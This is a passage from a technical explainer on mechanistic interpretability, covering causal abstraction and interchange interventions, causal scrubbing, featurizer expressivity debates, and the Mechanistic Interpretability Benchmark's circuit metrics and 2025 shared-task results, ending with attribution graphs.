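The third change affects activation values. TransformerBridge loads the original weights and applies folding and centring only on request. The migration guide from TransformerLens calls this the biggest change in behaviour. If a group moves an old experiment to version 3 by replacing only the line that loads the model, every old name still works, but many of the activations differ from the published ones. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing.

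TransformerLens and nnterp now both run the original code, so their addresses differ mainly in spelling, and a lookup table could translate most of them. That would help with tools such as CircuitKIT, which depends on TransformerLens. But both libraries are now also affected by changes to Hugging Face's Transformers library. Version 5, released in January 2026, reorganised much of its internal code, and such changes can move or rename the modules that a wrapper uses. A published address should therefore come with the versions of both the wrapper and Transformers.

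The same name can also refer to different quantities in different models. In TransformerLens, `hook_embed` gives GPT-2's token embedding straight from the embedding table, but it gives Bloom's after the model has normalised it.

### Role and evidence

An address identifies an activation but not its function, and when models share names, it is easy to assume that components with the same address do the same thing. `attentions_output[9]` is a valid address in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 small, it refers to the third layer from the end, which contains two of the name mover heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it refers to a layer less than a third of the way through the model's 32 layers, and the shared address is not evidence that any head there moves names.

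Even when two groups agree on both the address and the label, they may have different evidence for the label. Wu and colleagues looked for gender in Pythia-6.9B, using sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict the pronoun, and it scored 100 per cent at almost every layer and position. They then trained an intervention that swaps the activation's component along one direction between two sentences, and tested whether the model changed its pronoun. The intervention worked at far fewer layers and positions. A group could use either test to label the same address "gender", but only the second gives evidence that the model uses the information there.

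## Writing the algorithm as a causal model

Role names and addresses locate the parts of a circuit but don't describe the calculation those parts perform together. Causal abstraction is a way to write down that calculation and test it. The researcher states the algorithm as a small causal model, says which part of the network holds each variable, then makes matching changes to the model and the network and checks whether their outputs still agree. Wang and colleagues' formula for the IOI task is close to such a model, since it predicts Mary's lead from two variables, the position and identity of the repeated name.

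Atticus Geiger has developed the approach for neural networks with various co-authors since 2020. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present it as an answer to an old question in philosophy: what does it take for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a particular algorithm? Their definition starts from a translation between the states of the system and the states of the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the system if

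translation of (system run after change i) = algorithm run after (translation of change i)

for every change i that the translation covers. Matching outputs on ordinary inputs are therefore not enough. The two must also agree about what would happen if an intermediate value were different.

### The carry in two-digit addition

The MIB benchmark has one track for circuits and another for causal variables. One of its tasks in the second track is adding two numbers of up to two digits. The causal model is the method children learn at school:

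- carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0
- leading part of the answer = carry + the two tens digits
- last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits

MIB's text sets the carry to 1 only when the ones digits sum to more than 10, which would give the wrong answer for 13 + 27, where they sum to exactly 10. The error is easy to spot because the algorithm is written as rules.

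The next step is to say where the network might hold the carry. In a small hand-built network that Geiger and colleagues describe, a variable corresponds to a pair of neurons. One computes max(0, a − b) and the other max(0, b − a), so the two are equal exactly when a and b are the same number. Variables in trained networks rarely correspond so neatly to particular neurons, so researchers pass the hidden vector through a featurizer, a reversible function that rewrites it as a new list of numbers called features. A feature in this sense need not have a meaning. The alignment is the claim that a certain subset of these features holds a certain variable.

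Suppose a network stores the carry in the sum of two coordinates and something unrelated in their difference. On one prompt the coordinates are (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2. On another they are (1, 1), with sum 2 and difference 0. Replacing only the first prompt's sum with the second's gives a sum of 2 and a difference of 2, so the coordinates become (2, 0). This changes both coordinates but preserves the unrelated information.

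An interchange intervention makes a swap of this kind in the network and the corresponding swap in the causal model. MIB's example uses 17 + 25 as the original prompt and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual:

1. Run the causal model on 30 + 47. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run it on 17 + 25, where the carry would normally be 1, but hold the carry at 0. The leading part is now 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The last digit doesn't depend on the carry, so it is still the 2 of 7 + 5 = 12. The model predicts 32.
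3. Run the network on 30 + 47 and save the features aligned with the carry, which in the example are two features of the residual stream at the second number.
4. Run the network on 17 + 25, overwrite those two features with the saved values, convert the vector back and let the later layers recompute.
5. Compare the answers. If the network also outputs 32, this pair supports the alignment.

An output of 42 would mean the swap had no effect on the answer, and 77 would mean it carried over the whole second sum. The operation in the network is activation patching, as Geiger and colleagues note, except that it can replace part of a vector and its result is tested against a precise prediction.

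Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

IIA = (1/n) × Σ [ H(b, X ← X(c)) = N(b, Π ← Π(c)) ]

The sum runs over n pairs of an original prompt b and a counterfactual c. H is the causal model, X the variable, N the network and Π the set of features aligned with X. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. MIB leaves out pairs in which the network gets either prompt wrong, so a high score is not evidence about how the network makes mistakes.

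### Searching for the features

Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns the featurizer from the causal model's predictions. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and the number of features to swap. Gradient descent then adjusts a rotation of the activation space until swapping those features produces the outputs that the causal model predicts. The researcher scores the result on input pairs held out of training. The trained gender intervention in Pythia-6.9B, which swapped one direction between two sentences, works the same way.

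MIB compares DAS with desiderata-based masking (DBM), which starts from ready-made features and learns which ones to swap. These features can be the raw coordinates of the vector, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the entries of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector.

The benchmark's multiple-choice task shows how a counterfactual can separate two variables. The prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour, and lists brown as option D. The causal model computes the position of the right answer, here fourth, then looks up the letter at that position. If the counterfactual labels its options K, M, P and T and the right answer is second, swapping in its position variable should make the network answer B, the second letter of the original list, while swapping in its answer variable should make the network answer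 M.

The scores below are IIA percentages. Each is an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | DAS | DBM, raw coordinates | DBM, principal components | DBM, autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
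| Answer position | Gemma-2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer position | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | not run | 49 (99) |
| Answer letter | Gemma-2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
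| Answer letter | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | not run | 35 (99) |

For the multiple-choice model, DAS finds the position and the letter in all three networks, with at least 91 per cent accuracy in the best layer. Best-layer accuracy overstates how well the cruder methods work, however. Swapping the whole vector reaches 99 or 100 per cent on the answer letter because in some layer replacing everything also replaces the answer. Its average accuracy across layers is much lower because in many layers the vector holds both variables, and the swap moves them together.

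The carry results are poor. Half of the addition pairs use random counterfactuals, which change the carry about half the time, and the other half should always change the answer. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 25 per cent. MIB treats the Gemma-2 results as chance and reports only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. It suggests that tokenization may explain the difference, because Llama-3.1 encodes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 encodes each digit separately. The scores don't show whether the networks lack a carry variable or store one in a form that these methods can't reach.

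On IOI, the same approach divides the S-inhibition heads, which Wang and colleagues had grouped under one name. When MIB's designers aligned whole heads with the two signals, the best division assigned the position signal to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the identity signal to head 8.10. Using directions learned by DAS instead of whole heads reduced the mean squared error in the predicted lead from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity.

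### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, opened both of MIB's tracks to outside teams in 2025. For a causal variable, its *Shared Task* (2025) call asked for a script defining a reversible featurizer, a second script giving the token positions where it applies, and a folder with the trained featurizer, its inverse and a set of indices. The call describes the indices as "token indices", but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the dimensions of the featurizer's output that hold the variable. An evaluator needs those dimensions to make the swap.

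These files record the alignment precisely enough for someone else to rerun it. They don't contain the causal model or the counterfactuals, because the benchmark fixes both. A group with its own algorithm for addition would also have to publish its causal model and counterfactuals.

One team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track with two extensions of DAS. The first adds a small neural network to the featurizer during training, and the second adds only a non-linear function (tanh). The clearest gains came on RAVEL, a task about the country, continent and language of cities. In Llama-3.1 8B, the tanh method raised the average score from 58 to 70 per cent for country, from 75 to 84 for continent and from 63 to 72 for language. The neural network method did about as well.

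Arad and colleagues report significant gains "across tasks and models", but their figures support this less well outside RAVEL. On multiple choice, the averages rose by 0 to 4 points, and the private test set has only 50 questions. On the carry, the simpler method averaged 53 per cent against 54 for ordinary DAS, and both scored 65 at their best layer. The team didn't enter the more complex method for the carry, so the suggestion that a non-linear featurizer might find that variable remains untested.

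### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing, another formal way to state a circuit hypothesis. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between the nodes of the two. Researchers may first redraw the network's graph, for example by splitting an activation into one direction and the remainder, as long as it still computes the same outputs.

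The test replaces activations wherever the hypothesis implies the replacement shouldn't matter. If a node is supposed to hold only the carry, the test can replace its activation with one from any sum that has the same carry. Parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from random prompts. The procedure works backwards from output to input, choosing replacements separately for each branch. The score is how much of the network's performance remains.

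For 17 + 25, causal scrubbing might replace the carry's activation with the one from 38 + 46, which also carries a 1, so the answer should stay at 42. An interchange intervention might use the activation from 30 + 47, which has no carry, so the answer should become 32. Scrubbing therefore tests whether the output is unaffected by differences the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, while an interchange intervention tests whether a change has the predicted effect.

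The two tests therefore miss different errors. Suppose someone claims that the node holds both numbers in full. Scrubbing can then replace its activation only with one from an input with the same two numbers, so nothing changes and the claim passes. An interchange intervention could prove the claim wrong, because the output should be 77 if the claim is true. But swapping the carry leaves the rest of the network running normally, so it can't show whether the hypothesis has missed another part that the answer depends on. Scrubbing would usually expose the omission because it randomises everything outside the hypothesis.

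### Featurizers that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the featurizer, almost any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with almost any network that performs it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
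- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers
- the network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that if an activation uniquely identifies its input, a sufficiently complex featurizer can act as a lookup table. It can identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write in an activation that produces that answer. The featurizer then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

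Their experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple IOI algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. With a non-linear featurizer, IIA reached 100 per cent on randomly initialised models. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex featurizer gave near-perfect scores throughout training. A linear featurizer gave a near-perfect score only on the fully trained model.

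Training a flexible featurizer doesn't always succeed. In a second task, the network receives two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. One proposed algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer. Its IIA stayed around 50 per cent with every featurizer, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the one they trained.

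Geiger and colleagues answer the general worry by defining implementation relative to a set of allowed translations. A claim that a network implements an algorithm is incomplete unless it names that set, which could be linear maps or something wider. They argue for linear maps, noting that in earlier work on the four-object task, a rotation of the activations matched the algorithm but no grouping of individual neurons did. They also argue that later layers can easily read information stored linearly, and they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

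Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem does not apply under a linear restriction, but they object that imposing it means assuming how networks store information, which is still an open question. They cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. For example, a small recurrent network trained to repeat sequences, which Geiger and colleagues also discuss, marks a symbol's place by the size of its vector instead of the direction. Whether the linear restriction is justified depends on whether large language models do the same with the variables they use.

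A linear map isn't complete protection either, as Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies sometimes found above-chance scores on random networks. Testing on new prompts isn't enough, since the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models also came from prompts held out of training. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is a more direct check. Arad and colleagues ask for further controls on the non-linear entries to rule out that the featurizer itself has learned the variable. A record of an alignment should therefore give the type of featurizer, the number of features swapped and the score on an untrained copy.

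### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a restricted featurizer, more than one algorithm can fit. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that many algorithms can align with the same network. (Circuits themselves can also differ for one behaviour, which is a separate problem.)

Some of these cases are harmless. For the four-object task, one algorithm compares each pair and then compares the results. Another compares the first pair and does everything else in a single step. The second is a less detailed version of the first, so both can be true of the same network.

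Geiger and colleagues describe a harder case. Their first circuit compares each pair and then compares the results, as above. Their second stores the first comparison and the final answer, but never the second comparison. The first comparison and the answer together determine the second comparison, so a reversible relabelling turns the second circuit into the first. But to change the first comparison without changing the second, a researcher has to replace the rule that computes the final answer instead of just overwriting a stored value. Whether the second circuit implements the first circuit's algorithm depends on whether such replacements are allowed. A restriction to linear relabellings would exclude this one.

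A closer fit doesn't always make a better explanation. Suppose a network solves the four-object task except that it wrongly treats one pair of objects as the same. An algorithm that includes this error fits the network perfectly, unlike the ordinary algorithm. Geiger and colleagues say that, by their definition, the network strictly implements the version with the error. They suggest that the ordinary algorithm may still be more useful because it is simpler, may predict better, and lets a researcher describe the exception as a mistake.

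Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that experiments usually narrow the possible explanations to a class, not to a single one. They propose that researchers state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow and the explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. For addition, that would mean publishing the carry model's 65 per cent in the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B alongside the rival algorithms tested with the same swaps and their scores.

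## Circuits as scored edge lists: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A causal model such as the carry algorithm describes what a network computes but not which paths the information takes. MIB's other track, circuit localization, deals with those paths. Each entry lists a network's nodes and edges and gives each one a score or a yes-or-no label. The organisers test every entry on the same prompts.

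### The file

BlackboxNLP's call for its 2025 shared task asks for one folder per combination of task and model, with a name such as `ioi_gpt2` or `arc-easy_llama3`. The folder contains JSON text files or `.pt` files, PyTorch's own format. Each file holds a dictionary in the programmer's sense, a set of keys with a value for each, which has nothing to do with the trained dictionaries that supply features. The keys are the nodes and edges of the network, where a node is usually an attention head or an MLP layer. Entrants can fill in the values in two ways:

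- one file of importance scores, which are decimal numbers
- nine files of yes/no membership, containing at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the network's edges.

If a team submits scores, the organisers build the nine circuits by taking the top edges at each size. The resulting circuits depend on what "top" means, as this invented example for IOI shows.

| Edge | Score | In the top two by value | In the top two by magnitude |
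|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 to output | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 11.10 to output | −0.61 | no | yes |
| 7.3 to 9.9 | 0.42 | yes | no |
| 3.4 to 8.1 | 0.00 | no | no |

A file of edge scores defines a circuit only together with a rule for selecting edges. Ranking by value keeps the edges that help the model answer correctly. Ranking by magnitude also keeps the edge from 11.10, a negative name mover head that makes the correct name less likely. Mueller and colleagues use both rules, each for a different metric. They also warn that taking the top edges can leave a circuit with no complete path from input to output. To avoid this, they start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge connected to the circuit so far, but they needed this search for only one method.

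### What the benchmark fixes

Two files are comparable only if they describe the same behaviour in the same network, so MIB fixes the models, tasks, prompts and metrics. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions split into easy and challenge parts.

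The main results cover 11 combinations of model and task, leaving out tasks that a model can't do because a circuit for one would explain little. For example, GPT-2 small gets 6 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, so it appears only under IOI. Arad and colleagues give the cut-off as 75 per cent accuracy. Llama-3.1 8B scores 71 per cent on IOI, which is below the cut-off, but it always ranks the right name above the other choices.

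Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactuals. In one IOI prompt, Nick and John visit a car dealership, Nick offers someone a nail, and the model should name John as the recipient. The circuit track pairs this prompt with a version in which Bob offers the nail, so there is no repeated name for the model to rule out. For arithmetic, the counterfactual uses two different numbers. When the organisers test a circuit, they set every component outside it to its value from the counterfactual run.

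The metric, m, is the difference between the scores of two answers. Mueller and colleagues define these as the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to its counterfactual, but the IOI counterfactual has no right answer. In their table of notation, they describe m more loosely as the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer. For IOI, m is presumably the score of "John" minus the score of "Nick", which is what Wang and colleagues measured.

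The final scores come from a private test set whose IOI prompts use names and objects absent from the public data. BlackboxNLP also limits each team to two entries a week, which makes it harder to tune a method to the private prompts by trial and error.

### From faithfulness to CPR and CMD

For a circuit C in a network N, MIB defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the metric with every component ablated. Suppose the full model favours "John" by 3 points, the circuit by 2.5 and the fully ablated model by 1. Then f = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Dividing 2.5 by 3, the calculation behind the 87 per cent for Wang's circuit, would give 0.83 and credit the circuit with a lead that survives when nothing in it is running.

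Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that favour the wrong name, it might prefer "John" by 4 points, and f would be 1.5. A researcher looking for the parts that help the model would count that as a success, while one who wants to reproduce the model's behaviour would count it as an error of 0.5. Mueller and colleagues found that many studies mixed these aims, for instance by collecting every influential component and then grading the circuit on performance. They therefore replaced the single measure with two:

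- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve: CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk. Zero is best.

Here k is the share of the network's edges in the circuit, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. Integrating over size removes the need to choose a cut-off, so the scores compare discovery methods instead of individual circuits. The organisers approximate the integrals by measuring f at the nine size limits and at the full network, then joining the points with straight lines. They build the circuits by value for CPR and by magnitude for CMD.

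In a hypothetical example, two methods produce circuits that recover nothing (f = 0) at sizes up to 1 per cent and match the model exactly (f = 1) at 2 and 5 per cent. Method A stays at f = 1 at all larger sizes, while method B rises to 1.5 at 10, 20 and 50 per cent. A scores 0.985 on CPR and 0.014 on CMD. B scores about 1.32 and 0.35, so it is better than A on CPR but worse on CMD.

The example also shows a weakness in the formula. Method A has an almost perfect CMD even though its four smallest circuits are useless. Sizes up to 1 per cent take up only a hundredth of the range of k, whereas the 50 per cent circuit alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the total. A method can therefore have a CMD of 0.01 and still fail completely at the sizes a person might be able to read edge by edge. For small circuits, the faithfulness curve itself is more informative than the CMD.

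### Counting edges

The size limits need a way to compare circuits made of edges, whole nodes and parts of nodes. Mueller and colleagues treat a node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges, and a part of a node as the same edges at a reduced price. Their weighted edge count is

|C| = Σ (dimensions of u kept in C / all dimensions of u)

summed over every edge from a node u to a node v in the circuit. (They call a dimension a "neuron", whichever vector it belongs to.) Suppose a node has 768 dimensions and 100 outgoing edges, and the circuit keeps 192 of the dimensions. Each edge counts as 192/768 = 0.25, so the node costs 25 edges. In a network with 10,000 edges that is 0.25 per cent, which is too big for the 0.2 per cent circuit but fits the 0.5 per cent one. The whole node would cost 100 edges, or 1 per cent, and would not fit in any of the three smallest circuits.

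### How methods score an edge

Activation patching gives the exact effect of an edge on m, but it takes a run for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues developed from an idea of Nanda's, estimates all the effects from a fixed number of runs:

estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) × ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u and a′_u are the sender's outputs on the prompt and its counterfactual, and the last term is the slope of m with respect to the receiver's input, measured on the original prompt. In one dimension, if the sender's output is 4 on the prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, and the slope is 0.2, the estimate is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The full score sums these products over all dimensions.

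The estimate assumes that the slope is constant between the two values. If m has levelled off near the original prompt, the slope there is zero and the edge scores zero, however much the full swap would change the answer. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two runs. If five points gave slopes of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the average would be 0.4 and the estimated effect 1.2.

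EAP-IG has two variants. EAP-IG-inputs moves only the prompt's token embeddings from one version of the prompt to the other, and the network computes everything else from them. EAP-IG-activations moves the activations, one layer at a time. With five points, EAP-IG-inputs takes about 5 runs and EAP-IG-activations takes about 5 per layer, or about 160 for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

MIB also tests two other kinds of method. Uniform gradient sampling trains a mask to switch edges off while preserving the model's output. Information flow routes scores an edge by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without intervening on the model.

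### Results against random circuits

A method whose nine circuits all recovered nothing would score 0.75 on CMD and 0.25 on CPR, because the tenth point is the full network. Circuits built from random scores come close, with 0.68 to 0.75 on CMD and 0.25 to 0.32 on CPR. The table gives CMD for selected methods, all with counterfactual ablation, and a separate score on a test model called InterpBench.

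| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama | InterpBench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
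| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Node patching with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both metrics. Its CMD ranges from 0.00 to 0.22 over the 11 combinations, far better than random circuits on every one, though plain EAP beats it on some of the harder questions. Information flow routes does worse than random on three of the 11.

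Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP estimates, so its score of 0.49 on Qwen is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once. The backup name movers are an example. But uniform gradient sampling considers many edges together, and it doesn't score highest either.

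High faithfulness doesn't prove that a method has found the right edges, and in an ordinary network nobody knows which edges are right. For InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI through a circuit they had chosen in advance, following a design by Gupta and colleagues. The metric is AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Scoring edges at random would give an AUROC of 0.5.

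EAP-IG-activations scores highest, at 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, gets 0.71, the same as information flow routes, which does badly on faithfulness. Exact edge patching gets 0.28, so it tends to rank true edges below false ones. These scores come from one artificial model, and a circuit that researchers trained into a network may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself. Even so, the mismatch between these scores and faithfulness is a reason not to treat a good CMD as evidence that each edge on the list belongs in the circuit.

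### The 2025 shared task

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of BlackboxNLP's 2025 shared task. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in three ways. The first averages the scores from EAP and both variants of EAP-IG. The second starts edge pruning, a slower method that learns a mask, from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. The third, a hybrid, averages the edge-pruning scores with the three sets of scores used in the first.

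Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in a report with the same main title, left the scores alone and changed how to choose edges from them, in three steps:

1. Recompute the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and drop any edge whose score keeps changing sign.
2. Fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive edges and the rest by magnitude.
3. Pick the final set with integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that considers the circuit as a whole, instead of taking edges greedily.

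The table compares both teams with EAP-IG-inputs on the combinations that both entered.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2: CMD / CPR | IOI, Qwen: CMD / CPR | Multiple choice, Qwen: CMD / CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid (Mondorf and colleagues) | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edge selection (Nikankin and colleagues) | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

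Mondorf and colleagues report that their hybrid has the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard. Arad and colleagues, who wrote up the results, single out Nikankin's team for CMD and conclude that there is no clear winner. Both accounts fit the scores. The hybrid's average CMD is slightly lower over the three combinations that both teams entered (0.030 against 0.037), but Nikankin's team also entered six others. Arad and Belinkov co-wrote both the write-up of the results and Nikankin's entry, which is a reason to rely more on the scores than on the commentary.

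The improvement in CPR is clear on IOI, but the improvement in CMD is hardly visible, and the published comparison slightly overstates it. Arad and colleagues label their whole table as private test results, but the baseline rows repeat figures from MIB's main table instead of its separate private-test table. On the private prompts for IOI, EAP-IG-activations has a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen, the same as Nikankin's team, and exact edge patching scores 0.01 on GPT-2. Edge selection also does much worse than EAP-IG-inputs in one case, multiple choice in Llama, where its CMD is 0.45 compared with 0.14.

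The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their method scored 0.02 on CMD for IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen, fairly close to the 0.72 that random circuits scored. Arad and colleagues did not compare running times, so we can't tell from the results whether a small gain is worth the running time it requires.

The leaderboard stayed open to new entries after the workshop. Its code page on Hugging Face lists it as running and records a fix for ARC submissions. The leaderboard shows a plain average for each method and a second score that first passes every value through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so that no single column dominates. On CMD, the sigmoid makes methods hard to tell apart, because a perfect 0 becomes 0.50 and a random method's 0.75 becomes 0.68.

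### What the edge list leaves out

The rule for counting edges affects which methods score well. Mueller and colleagues write that node-level circuits probably score badly because each node counts as so many edges that these circuits can never be as sparse as circuits made of edges. Whole nodes would not fit in the smallest circuits, so the researchers ran the node methods on single dimensions. The rule would have a similar effect on a description like Wang's list of 26 heads. Its edge count would include every edge that leaves each head, even those on routes that path patching never showed to matter, while the count for a list of only the tested routes would include just those routes.

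Mueller and colleagues state that node-level circuits underperform on both metrics, but on multiple choice, node patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR of any baseline in Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87). EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.64 and 1.05, respectively.

A single number per edge also discards information. If an edge raises the right answer's lead by half a point on half of the prompts and lowers it by half a point on the rest, its average is zero, the same as for an edge that does nothing. A finished score file doesn't show which edges are unstable, so Nikankin's team had to go back to the training prompts to find them. The nodes have no token positions, so the file can't record that head 4.11 matters at "went" and 9.9 at "to". Brunello's method scores paths, so its scores have to be converted to edge scores before they can be submitted to the benchmark.

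The biggest omission is labels for what each component does. An edge list for IOI could include the edge from head 8.10 to head 9.9, but it has no field for the claim that 8.10 carries the identity of the repeated name. Two groups that disagreed about this claim could submit identical files and get identical scores. That is reasonable for a localization benchmark, which measures how well methods find where a behaviour happens. As a circuit description, though, the file covers only the units and connections. The benchmark supplies the model, prompts and test, so a group studying a behaviour outside MIB's tasks would have to publish those as well.

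Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no automatic test of completeness for the ordinary models. One candidate is to ablate the circuit and check that the rest of the network can no longer do the task, but they doubt this test because removing only part of a circuit often ruins performance. They also note that splitting MLP layers into sparse features might produce better circuits than using whole layers.

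The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper warns that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", in which methods improve on the benchmark and nowhere else. The benchmark includes multiple choice and ARC partly because few or no circuit studies had used them, but every new entry makes these tasks more familiar too. The danger is greater for methods that learn from earlier circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) trains one graph neural network (a network that takes graphs as input) to locate circuits across several pairs of models and tasks, whereas most methods start afresh for each pair. A shared edge format makes this training easier, but a network trained on a handful of tasks could learn regularities that hold only for them, so its scores on tasks it has never seen are the most informative.

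## Attribution graphs as a shared file: the Neuronpedia schema

MIB's edge lists cover whole heads and MLP layers, with scores averaged over many prompts. An attribution graph is more detailed but covers only one prompt. Most of its nodes are features from a trained dictionary, and its edges show how they combined to produce the model's next token. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, publishes a schema for files that store these graphs.

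A common example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised a direct link between the two cities, or it might first identify Texas and then recall its capital. An attribution graph can help distinguish these possibilities. If the model identifies Texas first, the graph should contain active features for Texas on a path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

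### How an attribution graph is made

The method comes from Anthropic, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described it in March 2025. It has four steps.

1. Build a replacement model. The researchers train a transcoder to imitate the MLP layers, then use it in their place. Theirs is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In an 18-layer test model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.
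2. Correct it for one prompt. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and add to each reconstructed MLP output whatever the transcoder missed. These corrections become error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values from that run. The corrected model now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
3. Calculate the direct effects. With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum, so the contribution of every earlier node has an exact value: edge weight = activation of the source × weight from source to target.
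4. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

This example of step 3 uses invented numbers. A "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them has a value of 2. The token "Dallas" contributes 0.7, a second feature contributes −0.2 and an error node contributes 0.5, so the total input to the Texas feature is 3.

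An attribution weight is the amount that one node adds to the next, while MIB's scores estimate an edge's effect on the final answer, so the two are not comparable. An edge into a feature with little influence on the answer can still have a large attribution weight.

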